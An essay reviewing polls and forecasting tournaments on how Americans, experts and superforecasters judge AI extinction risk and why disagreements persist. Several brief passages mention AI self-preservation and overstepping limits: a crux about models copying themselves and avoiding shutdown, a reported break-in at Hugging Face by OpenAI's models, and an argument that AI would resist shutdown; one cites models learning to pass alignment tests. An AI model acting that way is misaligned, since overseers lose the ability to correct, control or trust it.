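### Did AI follow the pattern of climate change?

Until 2025, politics mostly did not shape public views of AI. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) used a representative panel of American adults to compare opinions of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Respondents rated each group on qualities such as credibility, prudence and lack of bias. AI scientists got the worst ratings, mainly because people thought their work was having unintended consequences. But political ideology and media habits predicted opinions of AI scientists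 much less well than those of the other two groups. Walter concluded that AI had not become politicised in the United States, "at least not yet", according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*.

A University of Wisconsin survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025 also found little difference between the parties. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) report that 49 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans thought AI would be very or extremely risky for society. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies decision-making, found no significant link between political alignment and overall concern about AI. Its statistical model explained only 8 percent of the variation in people's concern, and only spirituality and being a woman had any noticeable predictive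 power.

Party is only a rough measure of the values in Kahan's theory, so a small party gap doesn't rule out a cultural one. In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023) measured such values directly, using a survey of 3,524 American adults. Individualism, egalitarianism and a general dislike of risk all helped to explain attitudes to six uses of AI. This gives some support to cultural cognition, but the survey covered the use and regulation of particular applications, and people's values might have less to do with how likely they think extinction is.

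There is also little sign that education or familiarity with AI has a consistent effect on worry. In the Wisconsin survey, 48 percent of people with no education beyond high school saw high risks for society, as did 48 percent of those with a four-year degree. In an earlier YouGov poll, 63 percent of people who used AI tools at least somewhat often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. But in summer 2026, Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reported almost no difference in general worry between daily users (48 percent) and everyone else. None of these results tests Kahan's prediction, which would require comparing the gap between liberals and conservatives at different levels of knowledge.

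### Trust in science and the views of experts

People's attitudes to science predict the benefits they expect from AI better than the harms. Eom and colleagues grouped respondents by how much they trusted science, deferred to scientists on public decisions and thought science benefits society. Of those with the highest scores, 37 percent expected AI to be very or extremely beneficial for society, compared with 18 percent of those with the lowest. The shares who saw high risks were much closer, at 48 and 53 percent.

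*Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022) surveyed US-based scientists who had published on AI. The scientists saw about as much risk in AI as the public did, but more benefit. They also disagreed with each other about its effects on society.

A 2025 report by Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, compared the views of 1,013 AI experts with those of 5,410 other American adults. It found that 56 percent of the experts and 17 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. About half the public was more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 15 percent of the experts. Yet similar majorities of both groups worried that the government would regulate AI too little.

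Pew drew its experts from people who had written for or spoken at AI conferences, so many of them had chosen a career in AI. People who expect little good from a technology are less likely to work on it. The gap in optimism may therefore reflect who enters the field as much as what they know. The gap also doesn't show which group thinks catastrophe is more likely, because an expert can expect large benefits and still see a serious chance of disaster.

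### The party gap in 2026

Republicans had been more concerned about AI than Democrats since 2021, but in June 2025 the two American parties were level. Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* reported that 51 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The parties have since moved apart.

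In late May 2026, YouGov (2026) still found only a small difference between the parties on whether AI was advancing too quickly. By September the gaps were much larger. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Three-quarters of Democrats and just over half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), Democrats were almost twice as likely as Republicans to call the risks of AI very serious. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) found in October that a third of adults saw a "high risk" of human extinction from AI's growth, and more Democrats than Republicans held this view.

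| Pollster | Date | What respondents said | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI | 51 | 50 |
| Eom and colleagues | Oct 2025 | Very or extremely risky for society | 49 | 47 |
| YouGov | May–June 2026 | Advancing too quickly | 71 | 66 |
| YouGov | Sept 2026 | Risks are very serious | 53 | 29 |
| AP-NORC | Sept 2026 | Developing too fast | 76 | 54 |
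| ABC News | Oct 2026 | Bad for society | 63 | 47 |
| ABC News | Oct 2026 | High risk of human extinction | 40 | 24 |

These pollsters asked different questions, which could account for some of the increase, so a repeated question is better evidence. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned in 2023 about AI causing the end of humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61 and 44 percent. Nearly all of the new gap came from liberals becoming more worried.

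Even so, party is a weak predictor of any one person's view. Forty percent of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 24 percent of Republicans. If the parties are about the same size, that gap means party membership accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation in their members' answers.

### Which harms divide the parties?

The partisan gap varies with the kind of harm. In the October ABC News poll, majorities of both parties saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems and eliminate many jobs. Democrats were 13 points more likely than Republicans to see a high risk that people would lose the ability to make decisions without AI. The gap was 16 points for extinction and 30 for economic inequality, which 66 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans called a high risk.

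Kahan's theory would predict a large gap in concern about inequality, because egalitarians care about it most and the obvious remedies involve regulation or redistribution. Clearer Thinking found a slight gap in that direction, with conservatives less worried than others about inequality and discrimination. Extinction threatens hierarchical individualists as much as anyone else, so the theory gives less reason to expect a gap there. But the main proposals for preventing extinction would restrict companies, and people who dislike such restrictions may come to doubt the risk.

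The parties agree more about broad aims than about how to achieve them. According to Labow, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with countries such as China, while Democrats cared more about the environment. In a May 2026 poll by Fox News (2026), about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate its AI rules with other countries, while about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. A treaty to prevent catastrophe could therefore divide people who agree that AI must stay under human control.

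### Party leaders, campaign money and the White House

By September 2026, party leaders had taken opposite positions. President Donald Trump, a Republican, called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to ABC News, and opposed slowing AI down because China might gain an advantage. The Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen wanted to "pump the brakes" until the government had set rules, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Voters who know little about a subject often follow politicians they trust, so these statements may have pushed the parties' voters apart.

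They can't be the whole explanation, because some of the change came earlier. In late 2024, Rutgers researchers found that 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. When they surveyed 5,154 adults in July 2026, the figures were 44 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans. They recruited respondents from online panels rather than by random sampling, but that alone is unlikely to explain a reversal of this size.

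Republicans were the more concerned party in the first survey, when Joe Biden was president, but not in the second, after Trump took office. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found a similar reversal in doubts about whether the government could regulate AI effectively. CBS News found in May 2026 that most Democrats doubted government policy would ensure the appropriate use of AI, while Republicans were divided.

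People may trust a powerful technology more when their own party oversees it. If this form of group loyalty, rather than deep values, explains the gap between the parties, the gap should shrink or reverse under a Democratic president. If values are the cause, the gap should outlast a change of government, as it has for climate change. Pollsters could also test the influence of leaders by showing people the same warning and randomly attributing it to a Republican, a Democrat or a scientist.

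The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reports that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put tens of millions of dollars into the 2026 midterm elections to support AI-friendly candidates and light regulation. The spending shows what wealthy donors want, but not that it changed voters' opinions. Neither party had yet gained a clear advantage on the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent the Republicans and 39 percent neither, Labow reports.

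Opinion could still change quickly, because few voters have had to take a side. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters, only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). People hold opinions about minor issues less firmly, so a campaign in which AI mattered more could widen the gap.

### Polls by advocacy groups

Campaigners for stricter rules also commission polls, which tend to show large majorities on their side. The AI Policy Institute, which describes itself as independent but works to influence AI policy, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 88 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. The institute calls the differences between the parties "negligible".

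That agreement may be real, but the question was easy to agree with, because an off switch sounds sensible and seems to have no downside. The institute's data show wider party gaps on other questions, such as an 11-point gap on export controls, which Republicans favoured more. It also carried out the poll before the large party gaps of September.

Support for stopping AI development depends heavily on what else people can choose. When the AI Policy Institute offered a choice between a temporary ban on more powerful systems and no regulation, 63 percent chose the ban. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, 21 percent chose the ban. The same effect may explain why two other polls seem to disagree. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which had campaigned for a pause, surveyed 2,000 adults and found just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause until developers prove that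 advanced AI is safe. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents had four options, and 30 percent wanted to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47 percent wanted to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

The polls also conflict on age. The AI Policy Institute asked volunteers from online panels whether they were more excited or more concerned, and found that 41 percent of voters under 35 were more concerned, compared with 73 percent of those aged 65 or older. ABC News, AP-NORC, and Eom and colleagues all found young adults more negative than older ones. Young people are often more excited about new technology, but that doesn't explain the reversal, since the other pollsters asked about harm or speed. On age, three polls unconnected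 to a campaign are better evidence than one by an advocacy group.

### When people call extinction "likely"

Public fear of extinction from AI varies widely with the question asked. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A month later, 33 percent told ABC News that the risk of extinction was high. In the early-summer poll that Jain reports, 27 percent said AI was likely to make humanity extinct.

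Concern is the easiest of these to express, because it doesn't require thinking the event is probable. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about the possibility of AI wiping out humanity, and 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. Some may have thought extinction probable, while others may have thought it very unlikely but so terrible that even a small chance alarmed them.

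The word "likely" is also less precise than it seems. In the earlier YouGov poll, 44 percent of respondents called AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 70 percent said the same of nuclear weapons, 67 percent of a world war, 62 percent of an act of God, 36 percent of a global inability to have children and 25 percent of an alien invasion. These shares add up to 304 percent, so respondents called an average of about three of the six causes at least somewhat likely. Since humanity can only die out once, many people must have used "somewhat likely" to mean well below an even chance, even if nuclear weapons and world war count as a single cause.

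This helps to explain why the public can sound more alarmed than experts but give a lower number, as it did in LEAP when estimating the chance of a much smaller AI disaster. The share of people who think extinction is likely also measures something different from the median estimate. If 27 percent of voters put the chance of extinction at 60 percent and the other 73 percent put it at 2 percent, the median would be 2 percent even though more than a quarter of voters think extinction is likely.

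Experts and the public may also picture different events. An expert asked about 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050 may think of a failure in a hospital network or a power grid, which could easily happen by then. Someone who knows AI disasters mainly from films may imagine something far bigger and give a lower probability. Many people may have no fixed number in mind, which would explain why the answer format mattered so much in the Forecasting Research Institute's study of college graduates. To compare the public with experts, it is better to ask for a number, with the same threshold and deadline, than to ask about concern, but the answers still depend on how people handle small probabilities as well as what they believe about AI.

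### Evidence from other countries

Almost all of this evidence is American, and the American party system may not be a good guide to other countries. In Britain, NatCen (2025), the organisation behind the British Social Attitudes survey, measured political values on two scales, from left to right and from libertarian to authoritarian. Both were related to views of AI and its regulation, and people with right-wing views tended to see the benefits more favourably across a range of uses. Support for business might explain this result, but trust in one's own party's government doesn't easily explain it, because the left-wing Labour Party had been in power for a year when the report appeared.

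Views on AI can differ more between countries than between American political parties. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, 50 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, one of the highest shares, compared with 16 percent of South Koreans. That 34-point gap is wider than any between Democrats and Republicans in the table above, although the question was about daily life rather than catastrophe.

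## Do the groups move closer when they argue?

If groups disagreed about AI only because they had different information, sharing it should bring them closer. Field's readings changed few minds, but they took less than five minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice given people much longer to persuade each other, about four months in 2022 and eight weeks in 2023.

### The 2022 tournament

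The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters. The rest were specialists, including AI researchers from leading laboratories, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who studied existential risk in general. Clancy describes four stages:

1. Participants made their forecasts alone.
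2. Superforecasters debated with other superforecasters, and specialists with other specialists. Everyone could then revise their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of specialists for another debate and another revision.
4. The merged teams saw each other's forecasts and arguments, and participants could revise one last time.

The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions with answers by 2024 or 2030. Accuracy prizes don't work for questions about extinction by 2100, so the organisers also rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. A forecaster has to understand how the other side thinks to do this well. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

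Karger (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, reports "minimal convergence of beliefs" over the course of the tournament. The blogger Scott Alexander explained in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) that the design was meant to combine the specialists' knowledge with the superforecasters' forecasting skill, in the hope that they would converge on good predictions.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2024 report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the final figures. The median AI specialist gave a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and a 12 percent chance of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The superforecasters' medians were 0.38 and 2.13 percent. Specialists were also more worried than superforecasters about nuclear weapons and biological threats, but the gap on AI was much wider.

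The AI specialists' median estimate for extinction by 2100 was eight times the superforecasters'. For 2050 it was 37 times as high (1.1 percent against 0.03 percent), and for 2030 it was 200 times as high (0.02 percent against 0.0001 percent). Both groups thought the risk would grow, but the superforecasters expected almost all of it to come after 2050.

Answers varied far more within each group than between the medians. Among superforecasters, the highest estimate of extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate, and some answered exactly zero. Most of the AI specialists' answers ranged from about one in a thousand to near certainty. The superforecasters' ratio matters less than its size suggests, because people who put the risk at one in a million and at one in a billion would probably want the same things done about AI. The specialists' range is more troubling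 because it runs from a risk many people would tolerate to one that would justify almost any precaution.

Some readers thought the debate had been too poor to test anything. Alexander suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that some of the "AI experts" might work on robot arms. Peter McCluskey, who took part, didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He admitted he had been unprepared to argue with intelligent people who thought recent AI progress was mostly hype. Another participant, Damien Laird, said that discussion in the teams dwindled.

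### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants

The institute designed its 2023 project partly to answer these complaints. It recruited 11 sceptics: nine superforecasters and two specialists. All had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament and stood out for the quality of their reasoning. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, suggested the first candidates.

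The sceptics read essays making the case for concern before they started, and most attended sessions where they could question specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The two sides then argued on a private forum and in regular video calls that paired one sceptic with one worried participant. In the calls, participants had to summarise each other's views before looking for the source of their disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

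| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Worried participants | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Median at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Range at the end | 2.4–55% | 0.0001–2% |

Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Five sceptics raised theirs, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. These changes were small and had little to do with the debate. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, then its most capable model, and regulators were starting to respond.

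By the end, the least worried member of the worried group (2.4 percent) was closer to the most worried sceptic (2 percent) than to most of their own group. The typical members remained far apart, even on a question with a lower threshold than extinction. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, the median was 32 percent for the worried group and 1 percent for the sceptics. The two groups therefore disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive in remote places.

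Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main problem either. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments for each side, and their summaries of their opponents' case closely matched what the opponents had written. This is fairly good evidence that the two sides understood each other, though people can repeat an argument accurately without grasping why others find it convincing. Some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

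People in other disputes have been stubborn too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes scholars who had worked with opponents on other disputes. About 34 percent reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24 percent reported no change and 41 percent said it was complicated. It's less surprising that the AI participants moved so little, because they had mostly arguments to go on, whereas some of those scholars had run new studies together.

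### Could events before 2030 settle the argument?

Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas for events that might happen by 2030. For the most promising ones, participants estimated how likely the event was and how high they would put the risk by 2100 if it happened.

The best crux for bringing the sides together was whether an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, such as METR, would conclude by 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The median worried participant gave this a 25 percent chance and the median sceptic 1 percent.

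Even this would help little, as one pair's forecasts show. The sceptic put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.2 percent and the worried participant put it at 22.9 percent, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If METR found these abilities, the worried participant's estimate would rise to 30.5 percent and the sceptic's would barely change, so the gap would grow to about 30 points. If METR didn't find them, the worried participant's estimate would fall to 19.4 percent and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. The pair's combined forecasts give a 22 percent chance that METR finds the abilities, so the expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points, roughly one point less than before.

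Much of the expected agreement comes from the worried group lowering its estimates if nothing alarming happens. The median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1 to 1 percent if METR found these abilities, but thought such a finding very unlikely.

Arithmetic also limits how much sceptics can expect to change their minds. A person's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone who sees a 10 percent chance of later putting the risk at 1 percent must already put it at 0.1 percent or more. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1 percent therefore can't consistently expect a large change, however open-minded they are. Sceptics' cruxes are weak partly because their starting estimates are so low.

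Some popular topics hardly mattered to either group. The median participant in each would not have changed their estimate of the risk if American economic growth averaged at least 4 percent a year until 2030, or if the US government required tests of AI systems before release. Much faster growth divided the participants. Ten of the 22 thought the risk would be higher if the world economy grew by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070, eight thought it would be lower and four saw no change. Some saw such growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign that people had managed to control powerful AI. Both groups were split, so agreeing on a growth forecast wouldn't have settled much of the disagreement about risk.

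### A disagreement about when

The sides were much closer when they considered the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes. These included extinction, the loss of half the population, and people's average rating of their own lives falling below 4 out of 10.

| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Worried participants (median) | Sceptics (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
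| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30 percent because medians for separate periods don't have to sum to the median for the whole. Even so, worried participants expected most of the danger this century, while sceptics spread it over a thousand years.

Both sides thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant areas by 2100, with a median probability of 88 percent among the worried and 90 percent among the sceptics. But the median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the worried and 2450 among the sceptics. Sceptics argued that the last few tasks would be the hardest to automate, that robots would lag behind software, and that people might decide not to use powerful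 AI widely.

This finding makes the sceptics look less complacent than the 0.12 percent figure does, and several of them described their own estimates as worryingly high. The two sides still disagree about extinction. The median worried participant put the chance of AI deliberately wiping out humanity by 2100 at 12 percent, compared with 0.02 percent for the median sceptic. Their thousand-year estimates are closer partly because they include milder disasters. There is also no evidence that anyone can forecast events as far off as the year 3000.

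### Who was right about AI progress?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute checked who had done best. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the average probability each group had given to the actual results of four tests of AI.

| AI result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
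| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than specialists. In 2022, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal in 2035 and specialists in 2030.

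Specialists also expected faster progress than superforecasters in climate technology, but there their forecasts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from specialists. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, as the institute also concludes in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Specialists may have understood AI better, or they may be more optimistic about technology in their own fields, and that optimism happened to be right for AI.

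The four AI results are also not independent, because the same general improvement in language models lay behind all of them. Each was between two and four times as likely on the specialists' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. Multiplied together, these ratios would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1 if the results were independent, but because they are related, the true figure is much lower.

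Even a large advantage on these questions would be weak evidence about 2100, because predicting extinction takes more than knowing how quickly models improve. The institute found no relationship between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so selecting the most accurate forecasters would not clearly raise or lower the estimate. Individual forecasters also did no better than simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of current trends, and neither rule could predict an unprecedented catastrophe.

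### What has happened to AI since

AI has advanced a great deal since these debates, as the proof of a Millennium Prize problem and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models showed. This counts against one of the sceptics' main arguments in 2023, that AI would develop much more slowly than worried people thought.

But progress alone may not have changed their estimates much. One of the questions in 2023 was whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. The median sceptic gave this a 20 percent chance, and the median worried participant gave it 10 percent. If it happened, the sceptic would put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.12 percent and the worried participant at 20 percent, both much the same as before.

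The break-in is more relevant, since the sceptics had wanted real examples of AI acting dangerously rather than theories about it. But it falls far short of a system surviving indefinitely while people try to switch it off. Asking the same 22 people again would show whether the sceptics count it as the kind of evidence they wanted. Experts as a whole don't seem to have become much more worried about mass death. The LEAP panel's 2026 estimates for 2100 range from 2 to 10 percent depending on AI progress, no higher than the 12 percent AI specialists gave in 2022, though different people answered.

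### The audience at Harvard

Estimates rose at the Harvard event in March 2026, but this is limited evidence that argument changes minds, because most people didn't change their answer. Of the 89 who answered both times, 54 chose the same band, 29 moved up and six moved down. The median began near 50 percent and rose by one band. Although the bands are 20 points wide, someone could move up a band by changing their estimate only slightly, such as from 59 to 61 percent.

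The audience was also unusual. Before the talk, 93 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, while about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates agreed in a 2024 survey. About 180 people attended, so the comparison leaves out roughly half of this self-selected audience.

The event didn't bring attendees closer together. On average, estimates rose by 12 points among people who had heard a little about the subject and fell by four points among self-described experts. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares report that greater familiarity was associated with lower estimates after the event but not before. Since only two experts changed their answers, most of this difference came from the rise in the less familiar group.

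Newcomers may move more because they have fewer settled beliefs. The participants in the institute's project had thought about forecasting or AI for years, and a new argument only added to the many they had already considered. So an hour's talk can change a newcomer's mind, while two months of debate barely affects an expert's. The talk's audience also became more confident, and confidence rose most among those least familiar with the subject, although a single talk can't have given them much basis for it.

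### Why does the disagreement last?

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people cannot knowingly go on disagreeing if they start with the same probabilities, know each other's current estimates and know that everyone is rational. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that the assumption of identical starting probabilities is doubtful in practice. Two people who start with different views of how the world works may still disagree widely after sharing all their evidence.

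Sceptics tended to start by treating survival as the normal outcome and asking what would have to go wrong. Suppose extinction requires five things to happen, each with a 30 percent chance if the earlier ones have happened. The risk is then 0.3 to the fifth power, or about 0.2 percent. Worried participants more often asked what would have to go right. If survival requires five things, each with a 90 percent chance if the earlier ones have happened, humanity survives 59 percent of the time and the risk is 41 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show how two careful people can reach very different estimates by framing the problem differently. Both sides also pointed to history. Sceptics noted that big changes usually take a long time, while worried participants noted that the arrival of humans had driven many large mammals extinct.

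They also seemed to have different standards of proof. The median worried participant would cut their estimate from 25 to 2 percent if experts chosen by their own side agreed that someone had found a solution to alignment that should work in theory. The median sceptic would not change theirs. This could mean that sceptics don't trust theory, or that an estimate of 0.1 percent has little room to fall. Events that would raise the sceptics' estimate are a better test. If AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030, the median sceptic's estimate would rise to 1.3 percent, while arguments about how such deaths might happen had hardly changed it.

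Group loyalty is the hardest explanation to test. For both sides, the most informative question that would be answered by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median worried participant's estimate would drop to 6 percent. Of the nine sceptics who answered this question, seven said that such a shift wouldn't change their estimates at all. Sceptics cared much more about whether superforecasters became worried.

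This looks like loyalty, but it could also be sensible. If someone whose judgement you trust changes their mind, they have probably learned something important. Rosenberg and colleagues consider this explanation more likely than simple deference to peers. Whom people trust may still depend on group membership, even if they sincerely believe they are following the evidence.

The 2023 project makes it unlikely that the sides disagree mainly because they haven't heard each other's arguments, and the weak cruxes suggest that different forecasts for the next few years explain only a small part of the gap. Neither project can separate the effects of starting assumptions, standards of proof and group loyalty, because the organisers recruited people who already differed in all three. The sceptics were mostly superforecasters, who had built their reputations by forecasting short-term questions, where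 slow change is usually a good guess. Many of the worried participants worked in a field that depends on reasoning about systems nobody has built yet.

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest testing whether the two groups also differ over long theoretical arguments in other debates. If sceptics of AI risk were just as doubtful about a complicated argument in economics or physics, where neither group has a position to defend, their standards of proof would be a more likely explanation than loyalty. If the groups differed only over AI, loyalty or specific beliefs about AI would be more likely explanations.

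## How much weight should a committed advocate's estimate get?

The sceptics and worried participants who debated AI risk in 2023 spent weeks on each other's arguments and still disagreed. Most people will never study the question for that long, so they have to decide whom to trust. Many of the best-known estimates come from committed advocates, including safety researchers who campaign for a pause and investors who campaign against regulation. These advocates often know a lot about AI, but they also have reasons to stick to their public positions.

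### Arguments and testimony

Suppose a campaigner argues that an AI system with almost any goal would resist shutdown, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. This argument is equally good whoever makes it. To refute the argument, a critic has to find a false premise or a faulty step, and the fact that the campaigner's income comes from worried donors is neither.

A campaigner who says only "I have studied this for ten years and I put the risk at 30 percent" is giving testimony. The listener has no argument to examine, so the campaigner's knowledge, honesty and motives all matter.

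In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who contradict each other. He calls a statement "esoteric" if the layperson can't check it and "exoteric" if they can. For most people, a claim about what happens inside a language model is esoteric, while a claim that a company has lobbied against a law is exoteric. Experts' arguments usually depend on esoteric premises, which a layperson has to take on trust.

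Publishing evidence reduces the need for trust, at least among people who can check it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to seize control. Good results on alignment tests may show only that training taught the model to do well on those tests. Cotra argues that safety standards can't develop while people have to rely on experts' "opaque judgment".

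### Goldman's five tests

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between experts:

- the arguments they give for their own views and against their rivals'
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what other experts think of their competence, including their qualifications
- their interests and biases
- their track records.

A layperson who can't follow every argument may still notice that one expert answers each objection while the other never does. Goldman considers this a reasonable but inconclusive sign of greater expertise. He trusts speed and fluency less, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are.

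Goldman illustrates the effect of interests with a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38 percent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap may not be due to bias, since companies might pay for studies of only their most promising drugs. Goldman worries more about biases that affect a whole field, because they are harder for outsiders to see. Researchers competing for money may exaggerate how strongly their evidence supports their findings, and their colleagues have the same reason not to object.

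Track records may be the best evidence of the five. Few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. An expert who repeatedly gets such questions right must know something that others don't.

The tests apply equally to people who campaign for caution and people who campaign for acceleration.

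| Test | Campaigner for caution | Campaigner for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Do they explain why developers wouldn't fix problems as they arise? | Do they explain how people would control a system more capable than themselves? |
| Agreement | Did their allies learn the case from the same books and forums? | Did their allies learn it from the same investors and companies? |
| Competence | Do researchers outside AI safety respect their work? | Do researchers outside the industry respect theirs? |
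| Interests | Donations, a job or a reputation that depends on the danger | Shares, customers or a reputation that depends on AI's success |
| Track record | Have they predicted disasters that didn't happen? | Have they dismissed problems that did happen? |

Both kinds of campaigner will often fail the test of interests. The sums are usually larger on the acceleration side, where investors have spent heavily on elections, but a modest salary can influence someone as much as a fortune. Experts who don't campaign may not be neutral either. Drawing on psychological research, Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices.

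Actions that require a sacrifice from the speaker are better evidence of sincerity, but people disagree about what counts as a sacrifice. In October 2026 Dario Amodei answered a critic by listing things Anthropic had done for safety that required sacrifices, such as supporting state AI laws and blocking dangerous biological uses of its models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the sacrifices were substantial but thinks other considerations left the company little choice in several cases. The critic's own list included Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power and its heavy spending on speeding up AI research.

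Some philosophers doubt that laypeople can use tests like Goldman's well. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees that a layperson has little hope of settling an expert dispute directly, but argues that judging the experts won't reliably lead to a better justified belief either. The tests are hard to apply to AI risk because prominent experts on both sides have excellent qualifications, obvious interests and no track record of predicting extinction. Laypeople may still be able to use the tests to identify people whose testimony deserves almost no weight.

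### What is a warning worth?

The value of a warning depends on how likely the speaker would have been to give it if there were no danger. Suppose, in a made-up example, that a listener thinks a new kind of AI has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous. Out of 2,000 such cases, 100 would be dangerous and 1,900 would be safe.

A committed campaigner would warn with probability 0.95 if the danger were real and 0.90 if it were not. In 2,000 cases, 100 of them dangerous, the campaigner would therefore warn in 95 of the dangerous cases and 1,710 of the safe ones. Only 95 of these 1,805 warnings would be correct, so hearing one should raise the listener's estimate from 5 percent to about 5.3 percent.

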